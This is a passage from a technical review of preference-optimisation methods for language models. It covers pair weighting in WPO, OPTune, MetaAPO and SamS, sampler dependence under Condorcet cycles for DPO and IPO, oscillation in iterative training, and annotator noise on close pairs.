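Weights also change the path of training. With plain gradient descent, a pair's weight acts as a learning rate for that pair, which matters when training lasts only an epoch or two. A network with 7 billion parameters could probably fit 60,000 labels almost perfectly, and if it fit every label, there would be no errors left for the weights to trade off. In most of the experiments below, a model scores the responses and the one with the higher score always wins. These labels have no Bradley-Terry noise, so training keeps widening the implicit gaps, and the stopping point matters even more.

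The efficiency result also fails if the weights depend on the label. Suppose the first response wins 70% of the time, and labels in its favour count double because they match the policy's ranking. The weighted share of wins is then $1.4/(1.4+0.3)$, or 82%, so training exaggerates the preference. The same weighting can help if many of the labels that contradict the policy's ranking are mistakes.

### WPO: the probability of the pair

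*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair of responses by $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the probability that the current policy writes both. If we drew pairs from the policy and kept only those that already appear, with a label, in the dataset, we would keep each pair in proportion to this weight. Training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

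The raw product of token probabilities would be useless as a weight for long texts. If one response has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 each and another has 300 tokens with 0.6, their probabilities differ by a factor of about $10^{20}$. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean over tokens, which reduces the factor to 1.17. It also divides each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. This keeps the weights of the policy's own responses similar even where many continuations are plausible. The resulting weight mildly favors responses that are likely under the policy. It is far from a full importance weight, which would also divide by the response's probability under the model that wrote it.

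The main experiments used 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs that other models had written. A second, hybrid dataset combined five responses from the starting model with one from GPT-4-turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, other models' pairs | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 24.4% ± 1.4 |
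| Llama-3-8B, other models' pairs | 28.2% ± 0.5 | 33.8% ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid pairs | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 42.0% ± 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, hybrid pairs | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 45.8% ± 1.3 |

With extra UltraFeedback pairs, the Llama model reached 48.6%, which the paper presented as a record for a model of its size in June 2024. Within each row, WPO had no more labels than DPO, so new information can't explain its gain over DPO. If WPO worked by correcting the distribution, the gain should shrink when more of the data come from the model itself. It shrank for Llama, from 5.6 to 1.6 points, but rose for Mistral, from 3.8 to 4.1.

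An ablation casts more doubt on the correction. Simulating on-policy pairs would require weighting by the probabilities of both responses, but weighting by the losing response's probability alone worked about as well as the full method, and weighting by the winner's alone was usually worse than plain DPO. Perhaps the loser matters more because lowering the probability of a response the policy never writes doesn't correct its output. If so, WPO would mainly be a way to focus limited training steps on mistakes the policy makes.

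On a mathematics test, however, Llama trained on hybrid pairs scored lower with WPO (66.7%) than with DPO (75.1%). Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting still performs worse than training on fresh responses.

### OPTune: the reward gap

*OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a loss weight with a rule for saving computation. In each round, the policy generates new responses only for the fraction $\rho$ of prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards, and training reuses the old responses for the rest. The loss weight is $s(\beta_2\,\Delta_r)$, where $\Delta_r$ is the winner's reward-model score minus the loser's and $\beta_2$ sets the scale.

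Since $\Delta_r$ is never negative, the weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so no pair can count more than twice as much as another. The effective sample size therefore stays above 88% of the actual number of pairs. The inverse-variance weight also increases with the gap, but far more steeply.

Chen and colleagues argue correctly that reducing two scores to a winner discards the size of the gap between them, but the weight makes little use of this information. A pair's loss keeps falling as the implicit gap widens, whatever the pair's weight, so the score changes the size of the pair's gradient without setting a target for the implicit gap. The win probabilities that Shi, Zhou and Du used as labels do set a target. The reported benefit of the weight is that training reaches the same win score sooner, which suggests that the weight helps optimisation.

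The regeneration rule is based on the second round, when 68.6% of the gain in reward came from the lower-scoring half of the prompts. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a prompt that happened to get poor responses would tend to get better ones on a second draw even without training.

OPTune's speed-up of 1.27 to 1.56 times comes from generating fewer responses. Generation took 71.8% of the time, so regenerating 70% of the responses makes a round 1.27 times as fast, and regenerating half makes it 1.56 times as fast. Choosing prompts at random saves just as much time, so the selection rule is only useful if it improves quality. In the experiments, Zephyr-7B-SFT was trained on 48,000 prompts for three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate at $\rho=0.7$ was 16.5% with the rule and 15.4% with either random selection or full regeneration. At $\rho=0.5$,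 it was 15.6% with the rule and 15.3% with random selection. With 805 test prompts, a difference of one point could easily be chance. In a study with eight participants, people preferred OPTune's answers to those from random selection 24% of the time and the reverse 15% of the time, and saw no clear difference between OPTune and full regeneration.

### MetaAPO: learned weights

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, let a small network set the weights. Their method, MetaAPO, starts from a fixed preference dataset and works as follows:

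1. Score each old pair by $\ell=\log s\big(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l)\big)$, which is high when the policy agrees with the label.
2. Feed the score to a two-layer network that returns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
3. With probability $1-w$, have the policy write eight new responses to the prompt, and let a reward model pick the best and worst as a new pair.
4. Train on these prompts with weight $w$ on the old pair's loss and $1-w$ on the new pair's. Leave the other prompts out.
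5. Every eight steps, adjust the network to reduce the same weighted loss on recent data.

Step 5 raises $w$ when the old pair has a higher score than the new one for the same prompt, and lowers it otherwise. A higher score means a lower loss, so the network learns to favour whichever pair the policy already ranks correctly by the wider margin. This comparison measures how well the policy already ranks each pair, and a pair it already ranks well has a small gradient. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the comparison as estimating where new data would help. Their theorem bounds how well the network minimises this loss, but doesn't establish that the weights improve the policy.

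On Llama-3.1-8B, MetaAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 43.2%, against 40.0% for online DPO with new pairs for every prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 47.7% and 46.6%. MetaAPO generated new pairs for 58% as many prompts, hence the claimed 42% saving in annotation. The annotator was a reward model, and MetaAPO also used the labels in the original dataset, so the saving is only in new labels. Total time fell from 395 to 186 minutes. Generation and scoring took 69% less time, which is more than a 42% cut in prompts can explain.

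Ablations on the Llama model separate the weights from the choice of prompts:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | New annotations, relative to online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MetaAPO | 43.2% | 58% |
| New pairs for every prompt | 42.0% | 100% |
| New pairs for a random half | 38.5% | 50% |
| Loss weight fixed at 0.5 | 37.7% | 67% |
| Network frozen during training | 40.0% | 61% |
| Fixed formula instead of a network | 40.5% | 61% |

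Labelling new pairs for every prompt didn't improve the result, so the advantage doesn't come from more information. Fixing the loss weight at 0.5 hurt the result most, making it worse than online DPO, which uses no old pairs. This fits the idea that the old pairs come from the wrong distribution and need less weight.

But the ablation doesn't show that the weights need to vary between pairs. A 58% annotation rate implies an average $w$ of about 0.42. The average is no higher among the prompts that enter training, because prompts with a low $w$ are more likely to be chosen. MetaAPO therefore gives new pairs more than half of the total weight, and a constant weight of 0.3 on old pairs might work equally well. The results also have no error bars. Human judges preferred MetaAPO's answers to GPT-4o's on 48% of 50 prompts, compared with 34% for a hybrid baseline, a difference of seven prompts.

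### SamS: weights of zero and one

*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) introduces SamS, a method that selects pairs within each training batch. SamS keeps 32 of every 64 labelled pairs for the gradient step and gives the rest a weight of zero. A scheduler network predicts the value of each pair from the policy's internal activations, with a bonus for uncertain predictions.

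The scheduler learns from a target with two parts. The first is the fall in the DPO loss from the current batch to the next, which is the same for all selected pairs. The second differs for each pair. It increases with the policy's implicit margin for the winner over the loser, and it is larger when the winner is less probable under the policy. This second part is nearly the opposite of WPO's weight on winners, which helped little on its own.

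SamS improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.8% to 33.6% for Mistral-7B and from 40.3% to 42.2% for Llama-3-8B. Training on a random half of each batch gave 25.2% and 37.5%. The gains can't come from extra information about a correct preference model, because SamS discards half the labels. Distribution correction is also unlikely to explain them, because the starting model wrote all the responses. Part of the Mistral gain may reflect longer answers, since the win rate rose by 11.3 points without length control but only 6.8 points with it. The scheduler's target uses log-probabilities summed over whole responses, as APL and DOTA do, so it may well favour long winning responses.

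Label errors are another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data until its accuracy on held-out preferences stopped improving. Accuracy reached about 64% with DPO and 67% with SamS. When they randomly flipped 20% of the training labels, it fell to 58% with DPO but only to 64% with SamS.

The implicit margin helps here because it depends on the label. Suppose the better response in a pair should win 98% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, about 21% favour the worse response, and 92% of those are flips. Discarding labels that contradict a confident and correct policy therefore removes mostly errors. Without flips, it would remove real evidence that the preference isn't unanimous. The gain on the original data may come from the same filtering, since human labels contain mistakes too. Faster optimisation alone is a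 less convincing explanation, because training continued until accuracy levelled off.

Accuracy was 63% when the method kept 25% of the pairs in each batch, 67% at 50%, 68% at 75% and 64% at 100%. Huang and colleagues also found that the method's advantage shrinks when the response pairs are of higher quality. The method took 2.4 hours to run, compared with 2.3 for DPO, and used 18% less memory. Adding a separate filter that first keeps the easiest half of the dataset raised Llama's win rate to 46.5%, but the filter needs about six more hours.

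To separate these explanations, one could take the policy from a weighted run, continue training it on the same pairs with equal weights until the loss levels off, and compare it with a policy trained with equal weights throughout. If the advantage disappears, the weights only made training faster. If it persists, one could then check whether it also persists on clean labels.

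## When preferences do not fit the model

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the policy can reproduce the true reward gaps, and the sampler covers all the responses, then the choice of sampler affects only how quickly and precisely training finds the optimal policy. If no single reward explains the labels, different samplers lead to different policies, and collecting more labels doesn't bring those policies closer together.

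### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every annotator is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this pattern, known as a Condorcet cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes recent work that traces part of the error in preference learning to such cycles in pooled preferences.

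DPO still has an optimum here. Suppose the sampler draws the two responses of a pair independently and picks response $j$ with probability $q_j$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a small gradient step makes a response more probable if it beats its rivals in the data more often than the policy predicts, and less probable if it beats them less often. Training therefore settles where the two averages agree for every response $k$:

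$$\sum_j q_j\,P(k\succ j)=\sum_j q_j\,s\big(r_\theta(k)-r_\theta(j)\big).$$

When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true rewards match every pair separately, so they satisfy this condition for any $q_j$. In a cycle, no rewards match all three pairs, so DPO can match only the averages, which depend on the sampler. The table shows the optimal policy for a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$.

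| Sampler's shares of A, B, C | DPO policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 6%, 0.4%, 93% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 93%, 6%, 0.4% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.4%, 93%, 6% |

When the sampler favours A, most comparisons involve A, which usually loses to C and usually beats B. Only 14% of the pairs of distinct responses compare B with C, a comparison B usually wins. C therefore gets the highest fitted reward, and because $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in fitted reward makes the policy produce C almost always.

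Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove the general result for policies with a separate parameter for each response. The DPO optimum is the same under every sampler that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. For the "only if" part, they consider a sampler that almost always draws one of two responses. The optimum must then reproduce the win probability of that pair. A policy that is optimal under every sampler must therefore reproduce the win probability of every pair, which is only possible under a Bradley-Terry model.

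Optimal designs are vulnerable to this problem because they save labels by inferring some reward gaps from others. In an earlier example with three responses, the best design never compared the top response with the bottom one. If a design never compares A with C in the cycle, the labels on the other two pairs fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a gap of 0.69 for each pair. That model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. A actually wins only 33% of the time, but this error can't be detected from the collected labels.

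PILAF has a different difficulty because its objective, the policy value $J$, depends on the true reward $r^*$. If no such reward exists, $J$ is undefined, and one must first decide how to trade off different annotators' preferences.

### IPO and the sampler

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the logistic loss of DPO with a squared one. In the notation used here, the loss for a comparison is

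$$\Big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

Averaged over labels, the best implicit gap for a single pair is its win probability minus one half. Even a response that always wins therefore gets a gap of only 0.5, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. Fitting all pairs at once gives an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{W(y)/\beta},\qquad W(y)=\sum_j q_j\,P(y\succ j).$$

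The implicit reward of a response is thus its average win probability against the sampler's responses, up to a constant. In the cycle, the IPO policy shifts in the same direction as the DPO policy, but less. When 60% of the sampler's draws are A, the IPO policy gives C a probability of 56%.

Unlike DPO, IPO depends on the sampler even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the sampler draws almost only the worst response, the best response beats a sampled one about 88% of the time and the middle response does so 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, IPO makes the best response 4.5 times as probable as the middle one. If the sampler draws almost only the best response, the win probabilities are 50% and 27%, and the best response becomes 10 times as probable as the middle one. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling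 more of the higher-ranked responses widens such gaps under certain conditions on the preferences. Their result for DPO is weaker because it covers only small changes to the sampler and weighted averages of the gaps.

The sampler can also change which response IPO ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. Under uniform sampling, IPO ranks B first because its average win probability is 63%, compared with 51% for A, even though A would win a majority vote against either rival. Chen and colleagues show that for any fixed sampler, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank such a majority winner first. If the sampler draws the majority winner almost every time, IPO always ranks it first, because every other response then wins less than half the time. But choosing that sampler requires already knowing the winner. It's also debatable whether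 A is the better choice here, since B's advantage over C is much larger than A's advantage over B.

Ranking problems of this kind disappear if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that the responses have an order in which the best of any three beats the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. IPO preserves this order under any sampler. Every Bradley-Terry model is strongly transitive.

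### Better responses in the data

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* assumes that preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this assumption, the sampler can change the solution only by leaving out responses. The DPO loss doesn't determine the total probability of those omitted responses. Including better responses can reduce what the sampler leaves out, but it also changes how informative each comparison is.

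The paper analyses this in the earlier simplified setting, where responses are normally distributed numbers. Best-of-$K$ sampling draws $K$ responses, keeps the one with the highest true reward and pairs it with a fresh draw. Suppose the policy's mean is $\delta$ standard deviations from the ideal response. For very large $K$, the selected response is almost ideal, and by the paper's formula its pair carries $(\delta^2+1)/2$ times the information of an ordinary pair. Selection therefore helps when the policy is far from the ideal response (2.5 times the information at $\delta=2$) and hurts when it is close (half the information at $\delta=0$). The formula assigns every label the maximum variance of 0.25, so it probably overstates the benefit when the selected response is an obvious winner.

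The paper also bounds the size of the gradient. In this bound, the apparent advantage of best-of-$K$ sampling close to the target depends on the value the paper states for ordinary sampling, which is half what the general formula gives at $K=1$. With the formula's value, the advantage near the target disappears.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on UltraFeedback pairs. One run used the original pairs, and a second replaced each preferred response with the one a reward model scored highest among several from the starting model. The second run's model won 52.7% of comparisons with the first's. A further round, using responses from the improved model, won 52.1% against the previous round and 58.6% against the original run. The 58.6% also reflects an extra round of training, so better responses may not account for the whole gain.

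### When the policy supplies its own data

In iterative training, the policy shapes the next sampler and sometimes the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The share $\lambda$ of sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The number $\alpha$ controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. For IPO, each round then gives

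$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,e^{W_t/\beta},$$

where $W_t$ is the average win probability against the mixture of current and fixed responses. For DPO, the fitted rewards replace $W_t$. Both versions assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation in every round.

The table gives the conditions for stable and unstable behaviour, translated into this notation. In a three-way cycle, each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+m$, and the reference policy and the fixed source are both uniform. $N$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of win probabilities with one half subtracted from each entry, and is at most $(K-1)/2$ for $K$ responses. For DPO, $q_{\min}$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest probability in the fixed source, and $B$ is the largest possible gap in fitted reward. The last column applies the conditions to the cycle above ($m=1/6$)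 with a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) and fully on-policy data ($\lambda=1$).

| Method and preferences | Condition | Behaviour | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, any preferences | $\alpha+\dfrac{\lambda N}{2\beta}<1$ | Converges from any start | $\beta>0.144$ |
| IPO, three-way cycle | $\alpha^2+\dfrac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$ | Oscillates | $\beta<0.096$ |
| DPO, any preferences | $\alpha+\dfrac{\lambda}{\beta\,q_{\min}^2\,s'(B)}<1$ | Converges from any start | No guarantee |
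| DPO, three-way cycle | $\alpha^2+\dfrac{16m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}\ge1$ | Oscillates | $\beta\le0.385$ |

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO is far inside its unstable range. If the initial policy gives A 60% and the others 20% each, the next policy gives C 93%. The three after that give more than 99% to B, then A, then C again. Each new policy gives the most probability to the response that beats the previous policy's most likely response. By contrast, when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and labels are unlimited, DPO with a fixed reference reaches the optimal policy in one round and stays there.

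Fixed data can stop the oscillation. In this example, small deviations from the uniform policy die out if less than 26% of the responses come from the current policy. The general guarantee for DPO requires a much smaller share, below 0.3%. For language models, $q_{\min}$ is practically zero, so this guarantee isn't useful for choosing the mixture. A larger $\beta$ also stabilises training. But if the reference follows the policy completely ($\alpha=1$), the cycle is unstable for any positive share of on-policy data.

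A moving reference causes a different problem when preferences are strongly transitive. At $\alpha=1$, IPO eventually produces only the best response. For smaller $\alpha$, any policy that training settles on has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{W/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$, so $\alpha=0.9$ makes the KL penalty effectively ten times weaker. Chen and colleagues' bound on how concentrated the policy becomes contains a factor of $\lambda$, which seems to be a mistake, because the reference has this effect even if all the data come from a fixed source.

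To test these results, Chen and colleagues built preference matrices for groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair, they chose one quality at random and passed the difference in scores through a sigmoid. This gave 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a larger $\alpha$ or a larger ratio $\lambda/\beta$ generally produced stronger oscillations on the cyclic matrices and more concentrated policies on the transitive ones. The simulations applied the update formula without a language model. Choosing the quality at random creates cycles artificially, so the counts don't measure how often real annotators' preferences are cyclic.

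### Weighting human-written responses

If a model is trained by imitating responses instead of comparing them, the weights define the distribution it learns, so they can change the result of training even when preferences are perfectly consistent.

In September 2026, Yuan, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* with answers that people had written and voted on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from Reddit and from StackExchange, which gives four settings. They weighted each answer in proportion to $e^{tz}$, where $z$ is its standardised rank among the answers to the same question and $t$ ranged from $-1$ to 1. With four answers and $t=1$, the most popular answer gets 61% of the weight and the least popular gets 4%.

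In all four settings, weighting by preference improved the fit to held-out preferences but lowered the likelihood of held-out human answers relative to equal weighting. Reversing the weights also lowered that likelihood. Both results agree with the theory, in which any preference-based tilt moves the target away from the distribution of human answers.

Yuan and colleagues also reassigned the weights at random among the answers to each question, ten times per setting. All 40 runs lowered the likelihood of human answers at least as much as the real preference weights did, and none improved preference fit as much. They conclude that weighting itself lowers the likelihood, whether or not the weights follow preferences. But random weights leave the target distribution unchanged on average and mainly reduce the effective sample size, here from four answers to about 2.3. Since the real weights lowered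 the likelihood no more than random ones did, the smaller effective sample could explain much or all of the drop. An equally weighted run on a smaller sample would help separate the two explanations.

DPO on pairs of human-written answers also improved preference fit and lowered the likelihood of human answers in all four settings. When the model had first been fitted to human answers, DPO made its generated answers less like human ones in every setting. Starting from the original model, DPO made them more human-like in three of the four, presumably because the pairs also provided examples of human writing.

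### Annotators and close pairs

Preferences can also depart from the model because annotators make mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels on very similar pairs may be noisy and expensive. None of the sampling studies described above reports how human error rates vary with how close the two responses are, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Disagreement on close pairs alone cannot measure it, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts a 50–50 split on a tie. Measuring it would require repeated judgements, for example from the same annotator with the responses in the opposite order.

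Suppose annotators flip a coin half the time when two responses are nearly tied, but always compare the responses carefully when the reward gap is 2. As the background section explained, guessing half the time on a near-tie leaves a quarter of the information, here 0.0625 instead of 0.25 for a fixed gradient difference. The pair with a gap of 2 provides 0.105. A design based on the model's label variance would favour the near-tie by a factor of 2.4, although its labels are only 0.6 times as informative as those for the other pair.

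Breaking ties with a systematic shortcut is worse than breaking them at random. If annotators choose the longer response in 60% of ties, the labels imply a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of length. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the longer response by 58. Yuan and colleagues found that length predicted preferences better than chance in three datasets, with scores between 0.59 and 0.67 (0.5 is chance). However, longer answers may also be better, and these scores are averages over all pairs, not just close ones.

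Errors on obvious pairs matter more with the inverse-variance weight. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 4 looks like 2.6, while a tie still looks like a tie.

Robust losses are designed to discount labels that are probably wrong. This requires a probability for each possible label, and *RE-PO* (2025) gives a general way to derive one from a preference loss. It applies the sigmoid to the loss for the reversed label minus the loss for the given label. For DPO, this reproduces the Bradley-Terry probability. A robust loss can then discount labels that contradict a large gap, much as SamS does. When two responses are tied, the label is equally likely to be wrong whichever one it favors, so a robust loss can't identify careless labels on close pairs. It can also discount correct labels when the policy is confident and wrong.

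Mixing in uniformly sampled pairs helps detect a wrong model. In the cycle, A would win about 33 of 100 comparisons on the omitted pair instead of the predicted 80, a difference far outside the margin of error. These labels are less efficient if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They also don't determine the right policy for a cycle, because uniform sampling is only one possible way to choose pairs.

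Another option is to model the annotators. Liu and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability by type of question when they choose who labels a pair. Reliability could also depend on how close the two responses are, although estimating this would require repeated labels. In the example with three groups, a separate reward model for each group would explain the cycle, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.
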